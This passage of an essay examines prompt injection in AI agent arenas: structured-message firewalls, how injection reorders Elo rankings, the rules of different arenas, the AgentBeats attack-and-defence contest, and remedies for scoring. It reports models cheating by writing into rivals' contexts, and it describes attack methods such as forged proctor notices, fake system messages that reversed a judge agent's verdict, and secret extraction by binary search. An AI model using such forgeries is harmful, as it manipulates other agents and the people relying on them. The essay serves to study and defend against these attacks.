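An operator can also let agents write freely and convert what they write. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, tested this for assistants that book trips, find housing or buy insurance by talking to a company's agent. The conversion has three steps:

1. A language model rewrites the incoming message as a set of fixed fields, such as a price per night or a star rating.
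2. A program that uses no model deletes every field that isn't on the list and every value of the wrong type.
3. The program replaces names with placeholders, so a hotel named after a command reaches the assistant as "hotel_3".

In travel planning with GPT-5, which OpenAI has since superseded, the success rate of attempts to manipulate the assistant fell from 55% to 1%. The success rate of attempts to extract private information fell less, from 89% to 21%, perhaps because a plain question can pass as a legitimate field. The travel plans were no worse.

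The camera's seller would receive a price of $310 and an age of four years, and the forged notice would be dropped because no field exists for it. But the program checks the form of a value but not its truth, so a buyer could still lie about any fact that has a field. A message could also mislead the converting model into recording a wrong but valid price, although the researchers argue that the checks catch the model's errors.

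Removing sales talk from messages in an arena would delete most of what a persuasive player does, whereas a traveller loses little when a hotel's sales talk is removed. The method is useful for measurement because agents can keep writing as before, so an operator can compare open and structured channels without rebuilding the agents.

### How the pool of opponents reorders a ranking

Suppose an injecting agent wins 90% of its games against opponents that obey its messages and 40% against those that resist them. A plain strategist wins 60% against both. If a share v of the opponents is vulnerable, the injector's overall win rate is

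0.9v + 0.4(1 − v) = 0.4 + 0.5v.

This equals the strategist's 60% when v = 0.4, so the injector leads when more than 40% of the pool is vulnerable.

Arenas often convert results into Elo ratings, which come from chess. An agent that wins a share p of its games against opponents who share one rating is rated 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points above them.

| Vulnerable opponents | Injector's win rate | Strategist's win rate | Injector's Elo above the field | Strategist's Elo above the field |
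|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in 10 | 75% | 60% | 191 | 70 |
| 4 in 10 | 60% | 60% | 70 | 70 |
| 2 in 10 | 50% | 60% | 0 | 70 |

The injector goes from 121 points ahead of the strategist to 70 points behind it, although neither agent has changed. In a pool of ten, the injector leads when five opponents are vulnerable and trails when three are, so two model updates by other developers could reverse their ranking.

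An injector's rating depends on how often it meets vulnerable agents as well as on how many there are. If two opponents in ten are vulnerable but play half of the injector's games, its win rate is 65% instead of 50%, which puts it 108 points above the field. During the first stage of MindGames, the organisers' baseline agents were always online, and some players raised their ratings by repeatedly beating the weak ones. In the final stage, the organisers matched the teams' agents mainly against each other.

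### The same games through three channels

An operator could isolate the effect of injection by running the same agents through the same scenarios three times, changing only the channel. The open channel delivers each rival's message unchanged. The filtered channel applies the same filter to every agent's messages, removing forged notices, invented rules and orders to ignore instructions but leaving arguments and bluffs in place. The structured channel delivers only the typed move. The private values, the order of play, the rival's role in the context and the code that checks moves must stay the same.

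Adding a third agent to this invented example shows why two channels aren't enough. This agent, the persuader, argues well and never injects. Seven in ten opponents are vulnerable to injection, and the filter reduces the injector's win rate against those opponents from 90% to 50%.

| Agent | Open | Filtered | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injector | 75% | 47% | 40% |
| Persuader | 66% | 64% | 50% |
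| Strategist | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The injector loses 35 points between the open and structured channels, and the persuader loses 16. These totals alone don't show that the two lose points for different reasons, but the filtered channel's results do. The injector loses 28 points when the filter is added, while the persuader loses 2 then and 14 more when its words are removed entirely.

An operator would report both steps for every agent and the number of pairs of agents that change order. In this example, the injector falls behind both other agents at the first step, and the strategist overtakes the persuader at the second, so each channel has a different winner.

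The method would misclassify persuasion as injection if the filter deleted honest arguments, and injection as persuasion if it missed forged notices. The operator can check the filter by including one agent known to inject and one known not to, and by having people read a sample of the messages it changed.

Developers would also adapt their agents to the channel. Running the same agents unchanged in each channel shows how much each one's open-channel score depends on the text it sends. If developers can revise their agents for each channel, the results show how well they can do there, and the filter has to withstand attackers who have practised against it.

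If an agent wins about 60% of its games, measuring the difference in its win rate between two channels to within five percentage points takes about 740 games in each channel. A large competition could manage this, since each agent in the MIT final played 1,176 negotiations. MindGames released a frozen set of strong agents with a fixed schedule of games for testing new agents. Its 96 games of Secret Mafia would measure such a difference only to within about 14 points, which is enough to detect the injector's fall in the example but not smaller effects.

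### Which studies come close

Albayaydh and Zhao ran the closest published comparison. Two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. Each agent valued one good twice as highly as the other good, and the two agents preferred different goods. An even split earns them 300 points in total, 75% of the 400 they could earn if each took all of the good it preferred. The agents negotiated in free text, in typed messages, or in typed messages that a program checked before delivery. Each of two small Llama models, both now outdated, played 30 negotiations per condition.

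Typed messages raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal to 100%, from about 97% for one model and 93% for the other. The value of the completed deals rose from 76% to 84% of the maximum for the larger model, but hardly changed for the smaller one, at 75% with free text and 76% with typed messages. Agents can evidently find good trades without free talk, though the free-text agents also received less guidance about how to proceed. The researchers emphasise that checking made results less variable, but for the larger model the reduction was small enough to be due to chance.

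No agent in that study tried to inject prompts, and both sides always ran on the same model, so the study has no ranking that the channel could change. It also lacks the middle condition, because checking typed messages is different from filtering free text. The travel-booking study includes attackers and compares raw with converted messages, but it measures attack success and plan quality, not how competing agents rank.

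MindGames ranks agents and has several kinds of channel, but each kind is used in a different game. The five qualified agents in the small-model division finished in a different order in each of the three games they all played. The winner in Codenames came third in Colonel Blotto and fourth in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Since those games require different skills, the changes in order can't be attributed to the channel. Sentient later ran Werewolf games without the jailbreaking agents but left the channel open, so the results don't show how those agents would have ranked without their injections.

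Roth and colleagues report how often each agent cheats and its win rate in the games where it didn't. Measuring that win rate requires only one channel. In the two-player games where agents could write into a rival's context, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 50% of the games in which it didn't cheat, against an average of about 46% for all 12 models. An arena could likewise report each agent's win rate excluding the games in which it used prompt injection.

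This figure can overstate the skill of an agent that cheats mainly when it is in trouble, because the remaining games are the easier ones. In the single-player puzzles, most models cheated more as the puzzles got harder. Replaying the same scenarios through a filtered channel avoids this problem because it keeps the hard games in the count.

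## Should a win by injection count as strategic skill?

An operator can learn how much of an agent's score comes from injection by replaying the same games through several channels. This doesn't settle whether that part of the score is skill, and arenas' rules differ on the question.

### What the rules say

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, ran seven-player Werewolf on GPT-3.5, a model now out of date. Their prompt told every agent not to pretend to be another player or the moderator. This may have been a technical precaution more than a rule of fair play, because the prompt also told agents not to write other players' lines, which a model can easily do when it continues a transcript. The researchers treat lying about one's role and inventing evidence against another player as normal play. But they count it as an error when a villager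 claims to have verified someone's role, since only the Seer can do that.

A year later, Sentient's *Rules for Agents* expressly let players pose as the moderator. Alibaba's "Who is Spy" platform goes further, since Hu and colleagues, who built it, list attack and defence among the abilities it measures. Players commit a foul by saying their own word, repeating an earlier speech or failing to speak, but the list of fouls doesn't include injection. Some high-ranking agents in a competition there used keyword filters and length limits against injections.

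Other arenas leave the question open. *MINDGAMES* defines which actions each game accepts at each point. In the talking phases of the Prisoner's Dilemma, those actions include any text a model can generate, so the software accepts a forged notice as a valid move. The definition doesn't forbid such messages, though a competition's terms of entry could. Kelly writes that Werewolf on Kaggle's Game Arena should test how well a model detects manipulation and how well it can deceive. The announcement mentions no rule about injection or posing as the moderator.

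The AIWolf Contest, a Werewolf competition in which agents may also meet human players, has no rule on impersonation in its general regulations, but some of its other rules restrict it. Agents must speak natural language and may not use any protocol or other format, so a forged notice inside tags would break the rules, but one in plain English would not. The organisers may also have speeches read aloud, for instance by a robot, in which case listeners would hear the forged notice coming from the player.

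### An arena where injection is the contest

In March 2026 the cloud-computing company Lambda and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, held a competition called AgentBeats Security Arena. Each of the 22 teams built an attacker and a defender, and every agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI.

In Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, the defender has a job, such as approving expenses, and returns its decision in fixed fields. The attacker repeatedly sends text meant to change that decision. It sees everything that has happened in the battle so far, but the defender forgets each attempt before the next one. A program awards the attacker a win only if the harmful result, such as a leaked secret, a reversed verdict, or an order 50 times too large, appears in a specific field.

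Lambda's *Keeping 100k battles of untrusted agent code in their lane* describes further rules the organisers needed to keep the scores meaningful. A defender that refuses everything is unbeatable but useless, so each defender also had to stay helpful in a sample of harmless scenarios. If a new version failed this check, the arena went back to the team's last version that had passed. An agent that crashed forfeited the battle, but its opponent did not get a win.

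The organisers also removed one scenario because Lambda concluded that it measured persistence instead of capability. Attackers had to discover a hidden salary band, and they found it by repeatedly halving the range, a method that can find one value among 1,024 with ten yes-or-no answers. So even where the goal was to attack, the organisers did not accept every successful attack as evidence of ability.

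### The case for counting such wins

Sentient told every team in advance that impersonation was legal. A team that left its agent undefended had the same information as Team 9, which forged the points notices, but made a worse choice.

Studying an opponent's weaknesses is also a normal part of strategy. Nobody would object to Team 14's practice games against the sample agents if those opponents had been people. On this view, it also doesn't matter if only machines have the weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games of Go against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, by exploiting a flaw that another program had found. His wins still count as wins at Go, even though the method would not have fooled a competent human player.

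The answer also depends on what the score is for. A company that sends an agent to buy supplies will meet sellers who try forged notices. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, the security company that ran the public injection competition, stresses that attackers broke all 13 frontier models. An agent that accepts 5 of 100 because of a fake technical warning has negotiated badly, and a ranking that ignores this would mislead the company.

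Critics reply that injectors know a glitch and lose their advantage once someone repairs it. Those who count these wins as skill can answer that all preparation against a particular opponent loses its value when the opponent improves. They can also point to AgentBeats, where the final ranking used 21 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen. Two teams moved by 13 places or more between the public and final rankings. One had built an attacker that recognised each public scenario and chose a specialised message for it, and it fell. The other had relied on general methods and rose. Lambda also grouped 1,433 winning attacks by their rhetoric. Four groups, containing 46% of the attacks, each won in several unrelated scenarios. Attackers in one group invented a memo and an approval code, which fooled both an expense clerk and an agent that reorders industrial supplies.

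Some skill in writing attacks therefore seems to carry over from one task to another. The evidence is limited, because it rests partly on two teams, and the other six groups of attacks each won in only one scenario. Every defender ran on the same model, so the results don't show that the skill carries over to other models. Wallace and colleagues found with GPT-Red that attacks developed against one model often fail on another.

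Even if winning by injection is a skill, it may not be the agent's, since people wrote the AGI-thon's forged notices. That is fair preparation if the arena ranks developers, much as a chess player may memorise openings that someone else analysed. But Game Arena ranks models, and a message that a developer typed into the prompt would be no evidence about the model. An injection that the model thought of itself would be some evidence, though possibly not of its skill at Werewolf.

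### The case against

A player who wins by injection has found a fault in how the rival's model separates the moderator's words from a player's, and needn't have understood anything about the game. In AgentBeats, about 9% of the winning attacks had a nearly identical version that failed. The two could differ by a single word, or by asterisks around a subject line. A good argument about the price of a camera doesn't normally depend on such details. But some of these pairs could be due to chance, since a model can answer the same text differently on different runs.

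The philosopher Bernard Suits's account of games helps explain what goes wrong when an agent forges a message from the referee. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole but agrees to use clubs, and the rules create the difficulty. On this account, someone who reaches the goal by breaking the rules has stopped playing and therefore hasn't won. Suits distinguishes the cheat, who cares about the goal but ignores the rules, from the trifler, who keeps the rules but doesn't try to win.

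By this definition Team 9 didn't cheat, since Sentient's rules allowed what it did. But a werewolf that believes the forged points notice becomes a trifler. It still speaks in turn and votes as the rules require, but it is trying to get itself expelled. Team 9's agent beats it without being better at hiding or at finding werewolves, because its opponent has stopped playing Werewolf.

An opponent's collapse is also weak evidence of the winner's ability. A seller giving away a camera doesn't show that the buyer negotiated well. Ratings such as Elo nevertheless rise for the winner by as much as they fall for the loser. Secret Mafia had a similar effect, rewarding agents for surviving other players' errors, and the MindGames organisers treated this as a flaw in their measurement.

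Counting such wins can also affect later models. Nadkarni and colleagues removed the jailbreaking agents partly because they wanted to train on the winners' transcripts. After an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, now outdated, was trained on these transcripts, its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.4% on a test of logical deduction and from 30.4% to 36.8% on a test of allocating people to teams, but fell from 63.6% to 55.6% on a test that involves jokes about names. If the winners had included Team 9's agent, the model would also have learned to write forged notices.

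People who hold this view can accept the objection that real rivals will try forgery, and conclude only that an arena should test whether agents resist forged notices. It can do that without rewarding the agents that send them. A real marketplace that discovers a buyer posing as its software can also cancel the sale and close the account, whereas in most arenas the score is final once the deal is done. An arena that counts the $310 camera as a success therefore exaggerates how much a buyer gains from forgery.

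### Four messages and four questions

Both sides argue mostly about extreme cases, so it helps to ask the same four questions about several messages. Do the rules permit the message? Would it work on a person who knows the rules? Would it get through a filter that removes forged notices, invented rules and orders to ignore instructions? Does a player need to understand the current state of the game to use it well?

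| Message | Rules permit it | Works on an informed person | Survives a filter | Depends on the state of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a rival to repeat its offers | Yes | Sometimes | Mostly | Little |
| Falsely claiming to be the Seer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, when played well |
| Claiming that a second Seer exists | Under Sentient's rules | Rarely | Depends on the filter | In part |
| Forging a proctor's notice | Depends on the arena | Hardly ever, if the sender is visible | No | No |

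The MIT competition allowed Pungas' agent to ask rivals to repeat their offers. Someone who has made three offers loses nothing by repeating them, because the other side has already seen them. The request helped Pungas' agent when a model supplied offers it had never made. A careless person might do the same, while an experienced negotiator asked for a "best and final" offer would probably invent one. A filter could remove the false promise of secrecy, but the agent could still ask the plain question. Such questions are generally hard to defend against. In AgentBeats, 222 of the winning attacks had fewer than about 100 characters and resembled ordinary questions, and Lambda notes that a defender trained to distrust short questions becomes useless. The request takes almost no judgement, since the MIT agent sent the same message in every negotiation.

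Lying about one's role, for example by claiming to be the Seer, is a large part of how people play Werewolf. Any filter that blocked the Seer claim would also silence the real Seer. A player who lies well picks the moment and keeps the story consistent with the deaths and votes, as Taylor did with the false Doctor claim. A player can also claim to be the Seer without paying any attention to the game, as Team 14's agent did. In *Team 14 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon*, its developer reasoned that two werewolves and one Seer might all make the claim, so nobody could learn much from it, and believed that constant lying is close to the best strategy in a game this simple.

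Most people who have played Werewolf would take the claim that there are two Seers as proof that the speaker is lying, though Sentient's instructions didn't specify the number. Team 14 also prepared listeners with a stock line about the game's rules being unusual. A filter that summarises messages might keep the claim. The developer first wrote it as a reply to the real Seer, and so as a response to events in the game. In the published code, however, every version of the opening passage mentions two Seers, so the agent makes the claim whether or not anyone has objected.

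People would laugh at the proctor's notice about bids above 3 if they could see that it came from the other bidder. They might well believe it if it arrived without a sender's name, so the weakness lies partly in the interface. Any filter that compares the claimed sender with the real one removes the notice. The notice also fits every auction equally well, because it doesn't refer to anything that has happened so far.

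The Seer bluff does well on these questions, and the proctor's notice does badly on all of them except, in some arenas, the one about rules. The answers can't simply be added up, though, because each question has a weakness. The organisers chose the rules, and that choice is what's in dispute. Asking whether a tactic would fool a person would also disqualify Pelrine's wins at Go. The filter test is partly circular, since whoever writes the filter decides which messages are legitimate. Some good honest strategies ignore the state of play, such as always letting the other side name a price first.

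Pelrine's games point to a difference that the four questions only partly capture. KataGo lost to stones that both players could see and that meant the same thing to both. The bidder that believes the proctor loses because it is wrong about which game it is playing. The second Seer is a milder case of this. In the ordinary Seer bluff, every player still understands the rules but holds a false belief about one person.

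### Who would judge a ban?

The simplest remedy is to forbid agents from pretending that a message comes from someone else. Of the four messages, only the proctor's notice breaks this rule. The harness records the real sender, so the judge only has to decide whether the wording claims a different one. That can be unclear, as with the MIT request, which only looked like an official form. The rule would allow Team 13's false claim that the Seer had vouched for it, because the agent made the claim as itself.

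A wider ban could cover false statements about the rules and so catch the second Seer, but it would also catch honest mistakes. The GPT-3.5 villager that claimed to have verified another player's role had misunderstood its powers, and a judge would have to guess whether such an agent was lying or confused.

People can't read every speech in a large tournament, so operators would probably use a model as the judge, and players might then attack it. *CriticaLLM* (2026) tested eleven ways of getting a model that referees a tabletop role-playing game to approve a forbidden action, including begging, jokes, lies about the rules, and inserting the field the referee uses to mark an action as valid. The researchers ran ten prompts of each kind 20 times, and the referee usually refused. The prompts were fixed, though, and an adaptive player would do better.

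In one AgentBeats battle, for example, the defender was a kind of judge, deciding whether a conference should accept a paper whose score was too low. A polite appeal failed in the first round, and so did a fake system message on its own. In the tenth round, the attacker combined the fake system message with a plausible story about an upload error and the authority of a review committee, and the defender reversed its verdict.

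Supporters of a ban can reply that the judge should work after the game and give players no feedback, so that they can't refine their messages against it. Lambda recommends keeping the referee outside the game, but its example is a program that only counts model calls, whereas a judge of messages must read what players write. The judge would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest speeches, a player who gave 250 speeches in a tournament would expect two or three false accusations, few enough for people to review before anyone loses points.

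A ban also keeps the arena from measuring how well agents resist forgeries, so an agent may rank first there and then lose money to the first forged notice it receives elsewhere.

### Two tournaments

Team 9, which had itself used forged notices, proposed running two tournaments, one that allows jailbreaks and one in which everyone must follow the regular rules. In the description of its agent, the team argued that Werewolf with jailbreaks is a completely different game from ordinary Werewolf, and that mixing the two makes it hard to tell how well any strategy works.

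Sentient's later games partly did this, but the organisers excluded the jailbreaking agents instead of asking their developers to play without injections. Under Team 9's proposal, the same team could enter both tournaments, and the gap between its two results would show how much it depended on jailbreaks.

The tournament with regular rules still needs a judge to decide unclear cases. These should be less common, though, since developers who like writing injections would have another place to use them.

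A harder objection is that the agents know which tournament they are in. An agent can safely distrust every notice where jailbreaks are allowed and believe every notice where they are banned. A company's purchasing agent gets no such warning and has to recognise the rare forged notice among many genuine ones, which neither tournament would test. Supporters could enter a few injecting agents in the regular tournament without announcing them, but then someone would have to decide how to score their games.

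### Scoring resistance but not attack

The organisers could enter these attackers themselves and leave them out of the ranking. In the camera sale, the seller's agent would lose $40 of surplus by obeying the forged line, and no competitor would gain. This would still penalise agents that can be talked into a loss, on the argument that they negotiate badly, but it would give developers no reason to write forgeries of their own.

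Dziemian and colleagues compared how well models resisted injection in a public competition with a similar structure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States helped design the competition.

A bargaining arena would need its own version of AgentBeats' helpfulness check, such as a score for deals with honest partners, to stop agents from scoring well by rejecting every offer. Some of those partners should send genuine notices, such as that the last round is ending, because an agent that ignores them has also failed.

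A more serious weakness is that the organisers' attacks, like any fixed set, will become outdated. Competitors who can win by attacking have a reason to keep inventing new messages, which is how AgentBeats collected its winning attacks. AgentBeats had every team build a separate attacker and defender. A negotiation arena could do the same and still count skill at injection, by publishing tables for attack and resistance separately from the bargaining ranking.

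No resistance score describes an agent completely. When Lambda began replaying the arena on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, the choice of attacker mattered about as much as the choice of defender. An operator would need to test agents against several different attackers before concluding that one resists better than another.

### Composite scores

An arena can add a second measure that injectors tend to do badly on, instead of judging messages. The MIT competition did this by combining the value an agent claimed with the other side's opinion. No one then has to decide what counts as an injection, and unpleasant tactics of any kind lower an agent's score.

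That generality is also the problem, because an honest but stubborn agent receives the same penalty. A successful forgery may go unpenalized, since a seller fooled into believing the last round has ended may be pleased to have sold its camera in time and rate the buyer highly.

Measures of play within the game have a related fault. Hu and colleagues report how accurately players in "Who is Spy" vote, as well as who wins. When the spy forged a system message confirming its innocence, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 68% to 26%. The drop shows that the forgery impaired voting, but a skillful bluff within the rules would also lower accuracy.

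Any formula also rewards something its designers may not have wanted. The "Who is Spy" ranking adds up points over all of an agent's games. Six players share 12 points in each game, and each loses 1 point to enter, so an average player gains 1 point per game and can climb just by playing more. Supporters of composite scores can avoid this by publishing the parts separately for readers to weigh, but then they give up the composite.

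### Outcomes, with the tactics disclosed

An arena could also rank agents only on results and publish how each agent got them. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that outcomes define an attack. They call their method "judge-free" because every game leaves a transcript and a payoff that anyone can check.

The AGI-thon already required teams to post a description of their agent and, according to *About*, a link to its code. Readers could use these posts to decide which wins to admire.

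Developers don't always describe their agents accurately. In the "Who is Spy" competition, some users declared GPT-3.5 but ran Doubao, probably to save money and confuse their rivals. Another top agent ran on a model from a different company than the one listed. A developer may not even know what to disclose, because an automatic search can settle on a forged notice that no person chose.

When operators publish every transcript, as MindGames did, disclosure doesn't depend on the developers' honesty. Publication also gives everyone working attacks, including people who would use them outside the arena. Operators could delay publication until the season ends, and defenders could learn from the transcripts, as Wang and colleagues' targets learned from their losses.

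Most readers will look only at the top line of the ranking, so they won't see disclosures kept in a separate transcript archive. The arena would have to print a figure next to the rank, such as the win rate in games without injection that Roth and colleagues report. Someone would then have to classify the games, so the arena would still need the judge that disclosure was meant to avoid. The judge's errors would do less harm than under a ban, because a wrong label would change one column that readers can check against the transcript, and the agent would keep its points.
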